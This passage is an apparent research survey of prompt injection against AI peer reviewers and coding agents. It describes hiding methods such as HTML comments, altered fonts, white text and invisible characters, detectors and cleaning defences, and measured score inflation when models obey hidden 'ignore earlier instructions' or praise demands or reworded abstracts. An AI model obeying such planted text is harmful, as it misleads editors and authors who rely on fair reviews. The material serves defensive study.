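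On GitHub, text aimed at AI agents is most often hidden in comments. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched the introductory README files of the two million most popular projects. They found hidden text aimed at AI agents in 107 of them, and 105 of those used HTML comments. Comments are a less common hiding place elsewhere on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), HTML comments account for about 4.7% of the injections in the body of web pages, and JavaScript comments for another 4.2%. GitHub removes styling that can hide text on other sites, which probably explains some of the difference.

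A comment in a program's source code can mislead an AI code reviewer even though it is visible to anyone who opens the file. Because it is visible, comparing the text a person sees with the text the AI receives won't reveal it. Filtering comments out of code is a separate defence with its own drawbacks.

### Fonts that draw one letter and store another

A font links each character's code to a drawn shape, and a PDF or web page can include its own font. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can change these links so that the code for one letter displays a different one. The reader sees harmless words while the stored codes spell out an instruction. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test AI reviewers with an instruction that looked like a copyright notice.

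An attacker can also keep the drawn shapes unchanged and alter the lookup table that programs use to extract text. Liu and Ming's version of this attack worked on all six text-conversion programs they tested. Reading an image of the page defeats both kinds of attack, because the image contains only the drawn shapes.

A filter that removes white or tiny text won't catch altered fonts or reordered text, because both leave every word on the page visible. A PDF can store the pieces of a page in any order as long as each has the right position. A person might therefore read a table row by row while an extraction program returns it column by column, which could attach a result to the wrong method. Text can also be extracted in the wrong order by accident.

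### Comparing the page with the extracted text

All these methods except source code comments and text in pixels leave a difference between the page and the extracted text. A screening program can look for it in five steps:

1. Extract the text from the file, with its position on the page.
2. Render the page as an image.
3. Read the image with character recognition.
4. Align the two versions.
5. Flag whatever appears in only one.

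Take the paper on hospital readmissions from earlier, and suppose one page gives this result:

| Extracted from the file | Read from the image |
|---|---|
| "We tested the method at one hospital." | "We tested the method at one hospital." |
| A 14-word request for a favourable review | (nothing) |
| "accuracy of 0.91" | "accuracy of 0.71" |
| "Müller" | "Muller" |
| (nothing) | "Readmissions per month" |

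Only the first of the five rows matches. The request is in white type, and an altered font has turned 0.71 into 0.91. The last two mismatches are harmless. Character recognition missed the dots on the "ü", and the axis label belongs to a chart that the authors inserted as a picture.

If the program flags every mismatch, an honest paper with a few charts and foreign names will cause many false alarms. If it ignores mismatches shorter than five words, it drops the two harmless ones and still catches the request. But it then misses the false accuracy figure, because a forged digit is as short as a misread letter, and that figure may matter more than the request.

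In Liu and Ming's tests, the Kimi service mostly kept hidden paragraphs from reaching the model, but most of the same hiding methods still worked when the hidden text was only a few characters added to a visible line.

### PhantomLint

Murray's program, PhantomLint, reduces false alarms by checking for hidden text only in passages that look like instructions to a model. It first compares the meaning of each block of text with ten typical phrases, such as requests for a positive review. If a block resembles one of them, the program renders the smallest area of the page containing it, reads that image with character recognition and lists the words that are missing from the image. It raises an alarm only if the missing words overlap with the suspicious ones.

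Searching only for suspicious wording would produce many false alarms, because people also write openly about prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for such phrases and removed some obvious noise. Of the 123 remaining candidates, 116 were false alarms, including many security discussions that quoted attacks.

PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 documents that Murray built to cover the different hiding methods, and in all 113 real documents that contained them, mostly CVs and preprints. It did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible. It flagged three of 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, and all three were false alarms, a rate of 0.092%. Two came from misread non-English letters and one from very small but legitimate print.

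PhantomLint's false alarm rate is low enough that a conference the size of AAAI-26 would have about 21 false alarms to check by hand. Screening took 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. One such laptop would need about 18 days for the whole conference, but a conference can easily use more machines.

The perfect detection rate deserves less confidence because Murray found most of the real documents by searching Google for typical injection phrases, several of which are also on PhantomLint's list. Both the search and the program could miss a request that is worded differently. Collu and colleagues found that authors can disguise an instruction enough to get past keyword screening while the model still follows it. PhantomLint compares meanings instead of exact words, which should help, but it is unclear how much.

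PhantomLint found none of the cases that the ICML organisers had reported among the accepted papers. Either the authors had removed the instructions from the final versions or the program missed them.

PhantomLint also skips hidden text that doesn't resemble an instruction. It wouldn't check the sentence containing the false accuracy figure or a paragraph of invented results in white type.

### CrackedPDFs

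Thienpreecha and Subramanian's CrackedPDFs, from July 2026, is a much larger test collection. They generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as handouts, memos and invoices, and made 29,322 PDFs from them. Of these, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction. The rest are harmless and include controls made from the same documents as the attacks, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a type of document.

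Their best detector combines features of the file, such as the amount of white or off-page text, with the wording of the extracted text, without comparing the text with an image. In a test on 2,919 PDFs not used in training, it missed 2 of 973 attacks and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.960 out of 1, compared with 0.651 for the best detector that used only the file's structure. A ready-made classifier given only the extracted text caught about a quarter of the attacks.

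Thienpreecha and Subramanian also report 95.9% accuracy on the 973 attacks and their 973 matched controls. That is about 80 errors, so nearly all of the 78 false alarms must have been among those controls. The detector wrongly flagged roughly 8% of the controls and almost none of the untouched originals. A conference's false alarm rate would therefore depend on how many honest papers resemble the controls, which can't be estimated from a collection of generated one-page documents.

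Another detector, which used only the words, got a perfect score, partly by learning to recognise marker words that the researchers' own software had added to the attacks. The researchers rightly discounted the result, and any perfect score on generated attacks is suspect for similar reasons.

The best detector also did badly on some hiding methods that were missing from its training. When an acrostic spelled out the instruction, the detector scored the attack higher than the matched control in only 42.4% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. The tests didn't cover scanned documents or attackers who adapt to the detector.

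### Honest files with mismatches

Many legitimate files contain text that a person can't see. PDFs can include replacement text for screen readers, and web pages include descriptions of images. A plain scan is a picture with no text to extract, so scanning software often adds an invisible layer of recognised text to make the document searchable. Technically, this looks much like an attack. A rule against invisible text would flag every scan with such a layer, but comparing the invisible words with the visible ones should clear most of them, because the two match apart from recognition errors.

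Conference organisers also create mismatches when they add trap prompts to papers. Pages that Ma and colleagues altered with their three recommended methods looked the same as the originals in six PDF readers and browsers. A conference that sets traps should screen submissions before adding them, or it will detect its own text in every paper.

Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that inspects a PDF's structure without rendering it. It takes under 0.3 seconds per paper, while rendering and character recognition took over 20 seconds on the same computer. But academic papers can have untidy fonts, and the scanner reported a suspicious font structure in 6.81% of 4,722 public ones. It could still serve as a quick first check, with rendering and character recognition reserved for the papers it flags.

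Hidden text is so common on GitHub that finding some is almost no evidence of an attack. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. After filtering out routine markers from automated tools, they still found hidden text in 3.4% of them. Only 43 of these 4.9 million items were attacks, about one in 114,000. Much of the harmless text comes from templates, which contain advice for contributors in comments that GitHub copies into each new item.

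### Cleaning the text instead

An operator can also remove suspect content without deciding whether it is an attack. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measured how well this works for AI systems that answer questions using web pages. The table shows how often the systems followed instructions hidden in different places.

| Hiding place | No cleaning | Markup cleaning | Unicode cleaning |
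|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text positioned off screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |

Markup cleaning and Unicode cleaning each helped mainly against their own kind of hiding, and neither did much about labels for screen readers. The rate for invisible characters is far higher than in Graves's tests without hints, probably because the encoding and models differed. The average fell from 24.9% to 4.7% with both kinds of cleaning and a rule that the model must cite a source passage for every sentence. Markup cleaning added 3.1% to processing time and Unicode cleaning less than 0.5%, so there is little reason not to use them.

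Cleaning can damage legitimate text, though. Graves warns that deleting every invisible character would break some Indian scripts and some emoji, and recommends targeting the patterns that encode messages. In the README files that Nakibly and Babo examined, almost all the invisible characters were legitimate, including those that Persian and Arabic spelling needs. An operator can reduce the harm by cleaning only the model's copy of the text, not the human reader's.

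Removing HTML comments can stop attacks hidden in them, but it also removes legitimate messages to AI agents. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models, and one small model carried out 19% of them. After they removed the comments, no attack worked. However, two thirds of the hidden messages to AI agents that they found were projects' notes to their own agents, for example to stop two agents from taking the same task.

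PDF filters catch only some hidden text. OpenDataLoader was the only extraction program in Liu and Ming's tests that advertised protection against hidden prompts. It blocked three of their 11 kinds of hidden text, and it didn't stop altered lookup tables or changes in reading order.

### What reading only the image leaves open

A conference could avoid most of these problems by turning every page into an image and giving the AI reviewer only the images, so that it sees roughly what a person sees. But character recognition can lose a minus sign or a subscript in an equation, or put a number in the wrong column of a table, and the reviewer might then criticise an error that isn't in the paper.

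The conference would also have to do the conversion itself. Gemini's website resisted all 25 of Liu and Ming's methods in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages. In a 120-page document, 21 of the 25 worked, which suggests that the service switched to extracting the text, perhaps to save money. The website gave users no notice of the change. A paper with long appendices could exceed such a limit, and an author could add pages on purpose to exceed it.

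Instructions in visible text get past both image reading and comparison. In Guo and Wei's tests, about half of the attacks that still worked after cleaning were instructions in the visible body of a page. An author might put such an instruction in an appendix that few people read.

Some submissions also include material that doesn't look like text. In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) stored a message as lists of numbers in a data file, which the receiving system's own software decoded into a report for the model. Detectors trained to recognise the message in plain English inspected both the data and the report. They caught every plain English version, but when the message was stored as numbers, the planted content still appeared in 94.3% of the models' answers, including those in which the model quoted the content but refused to act on it.

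Sinha and Chavan built this system for the experiment and don't claim that real products decode data the same way. A simple check for the report's format blocked the attack completely, but an operator has to know about a format before writing a check for it. An AI judge that opens supplementary data or runs submitted code may encounter formats that nobody anticipated.

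## How far do hidden instructions change an AI reviewer's verdict?

Many AI reviewers accept most papers even without hidden instructions, which limits how many more acceptances a hidden demand for praise can produce. Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, telling each model that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions. Four of the models still rated at least 94% of the papers on the accepting side of the scale. Human reviewers' ratings of the same papers were on that side 43% of the time.

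Each model reviewed the papers under three conditions: with no added instruction, with a sentence praising the paper and asking for high scores, and with a sentence condemning it and asking for low ones. The table shows the share of papers that five of the models rated as acceptable.

| Model | No instruction | Favourable | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
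| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Keuper reports in the summary that simple instructions produce up to 100% acceptance, but for Mistral Medium that is a rise of only one percentage point. The effect is clearest for GPT-5-mini, which accepted every paper it would otherwise have rejected. Lenient models already accept most papers, so the hostile instruction is better evidence of influence on them. Although no author would put it in their own paper, a fall in acceptance from 94% to zero shows that it determined the verdict.

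Without an attack, only two of the ten models in Keuper's results accept over 95% of papers, though the summary says many do, and three accept fewer than 15%. Neither sentence had much effect on those three, but they also gave ratings that don't exist on ICLR's scale, such as 4, in 56 to 70% of their reviews. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate, but using models that can't fill in the review form correctly would be a poor way to avoid the problem.

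Keuper's set-up probably helped the attack. The message to the model contained only the sentence followed by the converted text of the paper, so there was little to indicate that the sentence came from the author rather than the reviewer. When someone uploads a PDF to a chatbot and types a separate request, the model has more information for distinguishing the author's text from the reviewer's.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found the same leniency in GPT-5-mini's reviews of 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The model's ratings averaged 6.86 out of 10, against 5.70 from human reviewers, even though it had an example paper for each score for reference. According to the study, the model's ratings would have let in 479 of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected.

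That last figure depends on a generous cut-off. Zhu and colleagues set it at 5.0 because nearly all the accepted papers had human averages above that. A paper the model rated 5 therefore counts as accepted, although a 5 at ICLR means a borderline reject. The prompt also made a large difference. The model gave 50% of the ICLR papers an 8 when the prompt included the examples, 66% without them, and only 7% when told to act as the harshest member of the committee. An operator can evidently make an AI reviewer stricter with a few words, but that doesn't necessarily make it better at telling good papers from bad ones.

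### Instructions copied from real papers

The hidden instructions Lin found were mostly stock phrases. Collu and colleagues tested five of these on GPT-4o with two rejected papers, four different review requests and ten repetitions of each. The phrases had no measurable effect, but as in their smaller trial, GPT-4o gave the papers high scores even without the attack, which left little room for improvement.

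In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a larger sample and more models. They took one example of each of Lin's four types of instruction from real manuscripts and hid each one in white type on the last page of 100 ICLR 2025 submissions. Five models reviewed every paper three times with each instruction and three times with none.

The most effective instruction told the reviewer to ignore earlier instructions, praise the paper and recommend acceptance. It raised the average rating from 7.06 to 9.86 on DeepSeek's chat model and from 7.03 to 8.94 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by only 0.20 points on GPT-5. The simplest instruction, which just told the reviewer to write a positive review, raised the average by 0.05 points on GPT-5 and lowered it by 0.11 on Gemini.

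The most resistant model, GPT-5, was most vulnerable to a dictated outline of the review, which raised its average score from 5.73 to 6.97. Zhou and colleagues think GPT-5 learned in training to recognise the familiar order to ignore earlier instructions, which the outline doesn't contain. Their other results fit this explanation, since a request to recommend acceptance added 0.82 points by itself but much less in the combined version, which began with that order. An editor would probably also find a dictated outline the hardest type of instruction to notice in the finished review.

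When Zhu and colleagues tried the familiar hidden instruction on GPT-5-mini, the average score rose from 6.86 to 7.21. The topics of the strengths and weaknesses in the reviews hardly changed.

### Instructions written to work better

Collu and colleagues then wrote their own instructions. They phrased the demand for a high score as a preference of the person asking for the review, and imitated the markers that developers use to separate a user's message from other text. On 26 rejected papers, GPT-4o's average score rose from 7.93 to 9.79 with one version and to 9.01 with another. OpenAI's o3 went from 6.40 to 9.39 on two of the papers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7.23 to 8.19. The researchers also translated an instruction into another language to get past keyword searches, but the models mostly didn't follow it.

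Zhu and colleagues also found that specific demands worked better than general ones. In their tests, GPT-5-mini never gave a 10 without an attack or with the familiar general instruction. A hidden demand for a 10 worked in 30% of cases, as did a hidden demand to list only one weakness. The same demands worked on the older GPT-4o-mini in 57% and 81% of cases, respectively.

Zhou and colleagues automated the process by having a second model read the review, rewrite the instruction and try again, for up to three rounds. This raised DeepSeek's average rating to 10.00, Gemini's to 9.84 and GPT-5's to 6.99. These averages use the best score from any round, while the ratings without an attack are ordinary averages. Because scores vary, taking the best one would raise the average even if the instruction had no effect. This hardly matters for DeepSeek and Gemini, which each gained close to three points,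 but it may account for part of GPT-5's gain of 1.26.

An author usually doesn't know which model will review their paper, so it matters whether a hidden instruction tuned on one model works on another. Instructions tuned on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's and Gemini's ratings by two to three points, but instructions tuned on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's ratings by only 0.15 points.

*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 types of attack on 13 models, using 200 documents, and reports that they flipped decisions at rates of up to 86.26%. The highest rate came from the most effective attack on one open model, Mistral Small. This attack disguised the instruction so that the model had to reconstruct it. The documents included 30 conference templates with no scientific content, which the researchers used to test whether an attack could get an empty paper accepted.

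The tests on commercial models used 50 of the documents, and the attacks had far less effect. None of the 15 attacks changed the acceptance rate of GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini. The largest increase in acceptance rate was 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attacks backfired. Invented endorsements, for example, lowered the scores that several models gave. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, since Alibaba's Qwen3 resisted most of the attacks while Google's Gemma 3, which is about the same size, was among the most vulnerable.

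GPT-5-mini went from accepting 54% of papers to accepting all of them in Keuper's study, but its acceptance rate didn't change at all in Sahoo and colleagues' study. Keuper put a friendly sentence before the paper and asked for an overall rating. Sahoo and colleagues put more elaborate instructions at the end and made the model score seven criteria and give a reason for each. Any of these differences could explain the gap. A success rate measured with one reviewing system and one instruction can therefore be badly wrong for the same model under other conditions.

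### Twelve models and one instruction

Li and colleagues compared twelve models from five developers, keeping the system and the instruction the same. Their results, published in May 2026, cover 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. The models reviewed the papers as submitted, then again with one instruction at the top, hidden by an altered font. It was the familiar order to ignore earlier instructions and write only a positive review.

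The study measured the effect on papers that the model had first scored below 8, since the others had little room to rise. With Gemini-3-Flash, about three quarters of these papers got a higher score. The text gives 75.95%, but the rates for the three conferences are 74.2%, 73.3% and 74.3%, so the overall figure should be about 74%. With GPT-5.4, scores rose for 9.50% of the papers and reached 8 for only 1.78%.

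These rates don't show how many papers each model would have scored highly without the attack. The table adds this for NeurIPS 2022, where human reviewers had accepted half of the sampled papers. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that the attack didn't push any high-scoring paper below 8.

| Model | Scored 8 or more without attack | Of the rest, score rose | Of the rest, reached 8 | Scored 8 or more with attack |
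|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 96.4% | 94.1% | 98% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56% | 74.2% | 65.4% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 44.8% | 44.1% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 13.0% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The attack succeeded more often on Gemini-3-Flash than on GPT-4.1-mini, but it got slightly more additional papers accepted on GPT-4.1-mini (32% of the sample, compared with 29%) because GPT-4.1-mini had rejected more papers without the attack. Gemini-3-Flash gave 87% of the ICLR 2025 papers a score of at least 8 without any attack, and the hidden instruction raised that share by only about 8 percentage points. Three quarters of that sample were accepted papers, so some of the high scores were deserved.

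The most extreme rates came from very small groups of low-scoring papers. With Llama 3.3 70B, scores rose for 100% of the low-scoring NeurIPS papers, but the model had scored only about 20 papers below 8.

The rates also varied between conferences, which is hard to explain. With GPT-4o-mini, scores rose for 91.9% of low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023 but only 25.8% of those from ICLR 2025, although the instruction and rating scale were the same.

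Li and colleagues didn't review the unaltered papers a second time, so they couldn't measure how many scores would have risen by chance. They used the models' least random setting, but results from commercial services can still vary a little. Choosing papers with low first scores makes chance increases more common, because some of those scores were unluckily low and would rise on a second attempt. Chance could explain much of GPT-5.4's 9.50% rate, but it can't plausibly explain a rate of 74%.

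### Wording, position and repetition

Li and colleagues also varied the instruction on Gemini-3-Flash, using low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023. Wording mattered most. A demand for a perfect score brought every paper to at least 8, while an order not to highlight negatives raised only 36.7% of scores. A bare order for a positive review raised 84.8% of scores. Adding an order to ignore earlier instructions, the phrase that authors copied from one another most faithfully, reduced this to 73.4%. That agrees with what Zhou and colleagues saw in GPT-5, and the phrase may have weakened the attacks that used it.

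The evidence on position is contradictory. In these tests, the instruction raised 91.1% of scores when it was at the bottom of the paper, 73.4% at the top and 58.2% in the middle. Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference between the three positions on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On GPT-5-mini, Zhu and colleagues found that the first page worked slightly better than the middle, with 62.7% of papers getting an 8 compared with 59.2%. That fits what Torrielli and colleagues found with ChatGPT and Gemini. It would be unwise to screen only the first and last pages.

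Repeating the instruction didn't help on Gemini-3-Flash. One copy raised 58.2% of scores, while three to nine copies raised between 46.8% and 51.9%. Zhu and colleagues found no benefit from repetition either. The exception is a small test on GPT-4o, where Collu and colleagues hid a request to mention an irrelevant theorem. Putting it on every page instead of just the first raised the success rate from 5% to 80% for one paper and from 65% to 88% for another. Repetition may help only with requests that the model often overlooks.

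### Did the criticism become softer?

Where an AI reviewer gives no score, as at AAAI-26, an attack can only change the written criticism. Li and colleagues counted how often a review listed fewer weaknesses when the paper contained a hidden instruction than when it didn't. With Claude Haiku 4.5, this happened for 37.5 to 41.1% of low-scoring papers, depending on the conference, while scores rose for only 8.8 to 13.3%. They conclude that a model can give the same score and still write a less critical review.

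That is possible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. A review can easily list five weaknesses in one run and four in the next, and without a repeat run nobody knows how often that happens by chance. The count also hardly follows the strength of the attack. The demand for a perfect score, which worked on every paper, reduced the number of weaknesses for 27.8% of them, while the order not to highlight negatives did so for 36.7% despite raising far fewer scores.

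Two studies offer better evidence. Zhou and colleagues report that their instructions shortened the weaknesses sections of reviews and lengthened the strengths sections, and Zhu and colleagues obtained reviews that listed a single weakness. Neither study checked whether the missing criticisms were the serious ones. An editor would most need to know that, because losing a criticism about a missing comparison could change the decision, unlike losing a harmless complaint about figure labels.

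### Why a harmless request may still work

A model that resists hidden demands for praise may still follow other hidden requests. Most of the models that ICML's organisers tested included the trap phrases requested in hidden text more than 80% of the time. Collu and colleagues got similar results from o3. When hidden text asked it to swap some Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones, it did so in all its reviews of two papers. When asked to mention an irrelevant theorem, it did so in 99% of reviews.

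Hidden requests for something harmless probably work better than requests for praise because they don't conflict with the reviewer's request. A model can include a given phrase and still assess the paper fairly, which it can't do if it has to praise the paper regardless. Collu and colleagues suggest this conflict as one reason the stock phrases failed on GPT-4o. Developers also train models to recognise well-known attacks, and a request to include an ordinary phrase looks much less like one.

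Models also seem more likely to follow a request that suits the paper. GPT-4o mentioned the theorem in 80% of its reviews of one heavily theoretical paper and in 3% of its reviews of a paper without theory.

A model won't necessarily follow a hidden request just because it is harmless, though. When Collu and colleagues removed the imitation markers from the request for Cyrillic letters, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 90% to zero on one paper and from 95% to 5% on another. With the markers in place, it had also followed their demands for high scores. A fair test would give a resistant model such as GPT-5.4 a harmless request and a demand for praise in the same form, which none of these studies did. Without that test, a low success rate for demands for praise doesn't prove that a model ignores hidden text.

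### Defences tested on AI reviewers

Zhou and colleagues tested the simplest defence, asking the reviewer to look for injected instructions before it scores the paper. Without the defence, their attack raised DeepSeek's average score to 10.00. With it, the model detected the attack in 99 of 100 papers and the average fell to 7.27, close to the 7.06 for unaltered papers. But compared with their unattacked ratings, 25 papers still scored more than 1.5 points higher and 17 scored more than 1.5 points lower, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average.

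A two-step version did better, evidently because it deleted the instruction instead of relying on the model to ignore it. One call to the model looked for the instruction, the system deleted whatever it found, and a separate call reviewed the cleaned paper. This caught 97 attacks and left three papers with inflated scores and none with deflated ones.

They then asked a model to write instructions that would avoid detection, and the one-step defence caught only 24 of 100. These instructions were less effective, raising the average score by about one point instead of three, but 30 papers still ended up more than 1.5 points above their unattacked scores. They didn't test the better, two-step defence against these adaptive attacks.

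*SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains a reviewing model against an attacker that adapts to it. The attacker is a second model that learns to write hidden instructions, and its reward is how much an instruction raises the paper's score. The reviewing model then learns to prefer the review it gave the clean paper over the one it gave the paper with the hidden instruction. These two steps repeat, so each model trains against a stronger opponent.

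One defence trains an AI reviewer to give a paper the same review with and without an attack. The reviewer was trained on 500 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and tested on 1,286 from ICLR 2024. It accepted far fewer manipulated papers than the undefended reviewer, and under attack its ranking of papers agreed with human scores better than that of any other defence tested. However, a model that overrates a weak paper before training will learn to go on overrating it. The method also requires retraining the model, so someone reviewing papers with an ordinary chatbot can't apply it.

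Their attacks also worked on Gemini and GPT-5.4, even though they hadn't trained the attacks against those models. So GPT-5.4's low rate in the study by Li and colleagues shows that it resists one very well-known instruction, but a better one can still work.

The design of the reviewing system may also limit the effect of hidden instructions. In October 2026, Teo, Yamada and colleagues, in *Beyond Imitation*, compared four systems on 50 rejected papers with and without an attack. A separate model estimated the score implied by each finished review. The attack raised this score from 6.88 to 9.30 for the simplest system, which reads a shortened paper and writes a review. It raised the score only from 7.16 to 7.88 for AI Reviewer, in which a final stage combines several reviews without receiving the hidden instruction.

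Teo and colleagues suggest that keeping the instruction away from the final stage may explain the smaller change. But the score AI Reviewer itself gave still rose from 6.68 to 8.00, so the attack did affect the verdict. The four systems also don't all use the same model, so it's hard to attribute the smaller change to the design alone.

Their own system, which studies the paper in several passes before writing, had the average score that changed the least, from 6.44 to 6.70. The changes for individual papers had a standard deviation of 1.85 points, so some scores moved a long way and others fell. A dishonest author who expects rejection might accept that risk, having little to lose.

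### How current are the results?

The models in these studies range from GPT-4o and other 2024 models to GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, released in March and May 2026 respectively. Most are the smaller, cheaper versions that developers sell alongside their best models. Li and colleagues, for instance, tested Anthropic's Haiku and three of Google's Flash models, but none of Anthropic's larger models or Google's Pro models. A reviewer using a free chatbot may well get a smaller model, while a conference could afford a better one.

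Newer models resist hidden instructions better in some families. On low-scoring NeurIPS papers, the share of scores that rose fell from 96.4% with GPT-4o-mini to 55.0% with GPT-4.1-mini and 20.2% with GPT-5-mini, then stayed about the same with GPT-5.4-mini, at 22.1%. Google's Flash models did not improve. For ICLR 2025, the rates were 74.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 74.3% for Gemini-3-Flash and 75.6% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Resistance seems to depend on whether the developer trained for it, not just on how capable the model is.

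None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The most recent study, by Teo and colleagues, compares reviewing systems rather than the latest models. OpenAI's newest models probably resist the stock phrases at least as well as GPT-5.4 does. But they may not resist an instruction that an author has spent an evening tuning on them, since trained attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4.

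## Can a paper mislead an AI reviewer without giving it instructions?

Authors can mislead an AI reviewer even if it ignores hidden instructions, because it still has to read the paper they wrote. They can reword weak work so that it scores higher, or they can make up results.

Early attempts to raise scores through wording were crude. In 2024 Vyas Raina, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales showed that adding a short stock phrase to almost any text could raise its score from general AI judges, which grade things like summaries and answers to questions. The phrase gave the judge no instructions, but it was out of place, and a human reader would probably have noticed it. Al Masoud and colleagues include this work in their survey of attacks on AI judges.

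Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, included this method among 15 attacks on general AI judges. They gave each judge deliberately poor translations, summaries, programs and answers, and measured whether the attacks improved their results. Most of the attacks inserted instructions or fake output, and the strongest combined several of these tricks. Reasoning models were not consistently harder to fool. A commercial judge from Alibaba largely withstood the standard attacks but gave inflated scores when the researchers optimised the text and added a long suffix.

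A long string of odd text at the end of a scientific paper would look suspicious, though. Researchers studying AI reviewers have since turned to rewording that a person would take for ordinary prose.

### Rewording the abstract

Rewording a paper's abstract can raise the score an AI reviewer gives the paper, though ordinary paraphrasing has little effect. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) had models paraphrase the abstracts of papers that five AI conferences had not accepted, 128 for each conference, and left the rest of each paper unchanged. On ICLR's ten-point scale, the originals averaged 4.2 and ordinary paraphrases 4.6. When Kaneko showed the paraphrasing model the scores of its earlier attempts, so that it could learn which wording scored higher, the average rose to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model did the paraphrasing. Three doctoral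 students compared 64 of these reworded abstracts with the originals and rated their similarity in meaning at 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2.

Choosing the best of hundreds of versions favours versions that scored well by luck, so a fairer test uses a reviewer that played no part in the choice. The original papers averaged 2.7 across the five conferences, which use different scales. The reworded papers averaged 4.2 to 4.5 with the reviewer used in the search and 3.2 to 3.8 with other reviewers. The rewording therefore raises scores from other AI reviewers too, but much of the gain is specific to one model.

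Kaneko's search needed about 2,000 AI reviews per paper. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a much shorter search that took about five minutes and cost about one dollar for a ten-page conference paper. They tested it on 20 articles from the journal *Nature Communications* and 80 rejected conference papers. Of the rejected papers, 40 were from ICLR 2025 and 40 were AI-generated papers from Agents4Science, a conference that allows AI authors and uses AI reviewers.

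A model repeatedly rewrote the abstract, and an AI reviewer's scores determined which version to keep. The rest of the paper, about 96.5% of the text, stayed the same. The researchers tried three styles of rewriting: one kept the meaning exactly, one produced a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and one made the contribution sound more important. Writing from the summary worked best. With the best of the three styles for each paper, about 38% of attempts succeeded. The successful papers gained an average of 1.31 points out of 10 from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT 5.4 Mini.

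### What counted as success

Li, Zhang and colleagues had the AI reviewer assess each paper eight times with the original abstract and eight times with the new one. They counted the new abstract as a success if the average score rose and a statistical test showed that such a clear rise would happen less than 5% of the time if the two abstracts were equally good. The new abstract could succeed without changing the verdict, so this 38% is not an attack success rate in the sense used so far.

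The success rate was over 60% without the statistical test, but luck alone could produce a rate that high. If the original abstract and its three rewrites were equally good, the original would score highest only a quarter of the time, so at least one rewrite would beat it in up to 75% of cases. Luck could also explain part of the 38%, because if three useless rewrites are each tested at the 5% level, there is up to a 14% chance that at least one passes. Both calculations assume that the researchers picked the best of the three rewrites after seeing the final scores.

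The average gains exclude the papers on which the attack failed. If those papers gained nothing on average, the average gain over all papers was about 0.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.3 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

In the main tests, the same model rewrote the abstract and reviewed the paper, as if the attacker knew which reviewer to practise on. According to the study's summary, the attack works without any knowledge of the reviewing model, but the evidence for this comes from separate tests in which a different model or reviewing prompt judged the finished abstract. Attacks succeeded less often in those tests, although successful papers gained about as much as in the main tests.

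Scores were easiest to raise for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected. Attempts succeeded for more than half of the papers rated below 4, with an average gain of at least 1.25 points, but for fewer than 30% of borderline papers. Some reviews went from 3 (rejection) to 6 (borderline acceptance). But many of the clearly rejected papers would still have been rejected after an average gain.

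The attack was weaker on journal articles. With Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded on four of the 20 *Nature Communications* articles. With GPT 5.4 Mini, it succeeded on one, which is about what chance would produce. The researchers suggest that the abstract has less influence in these articles because they are about twice as long.

The changes within the reviews are more worrying than the size of the gains. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation, though a new abstract can make a paper easier to understand but not make its experiments sounder. Ratings also became more consistent across runs with two of the three styles. An editor who reran the review as a check would see more agreement and might trust the inflated score more.

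None of this shows that any human decision would change. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that inflated reviews could push editors towards acceptance, but their experiments involved no editors or human reviewers. The effect would depend on how much people rely on the AI review. At AAAI-26, few of the committee members surveyed said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. A journal that used AI scores to decide which papers to send out for review would be more vulnerable.

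### Rewriting the rest of the paper

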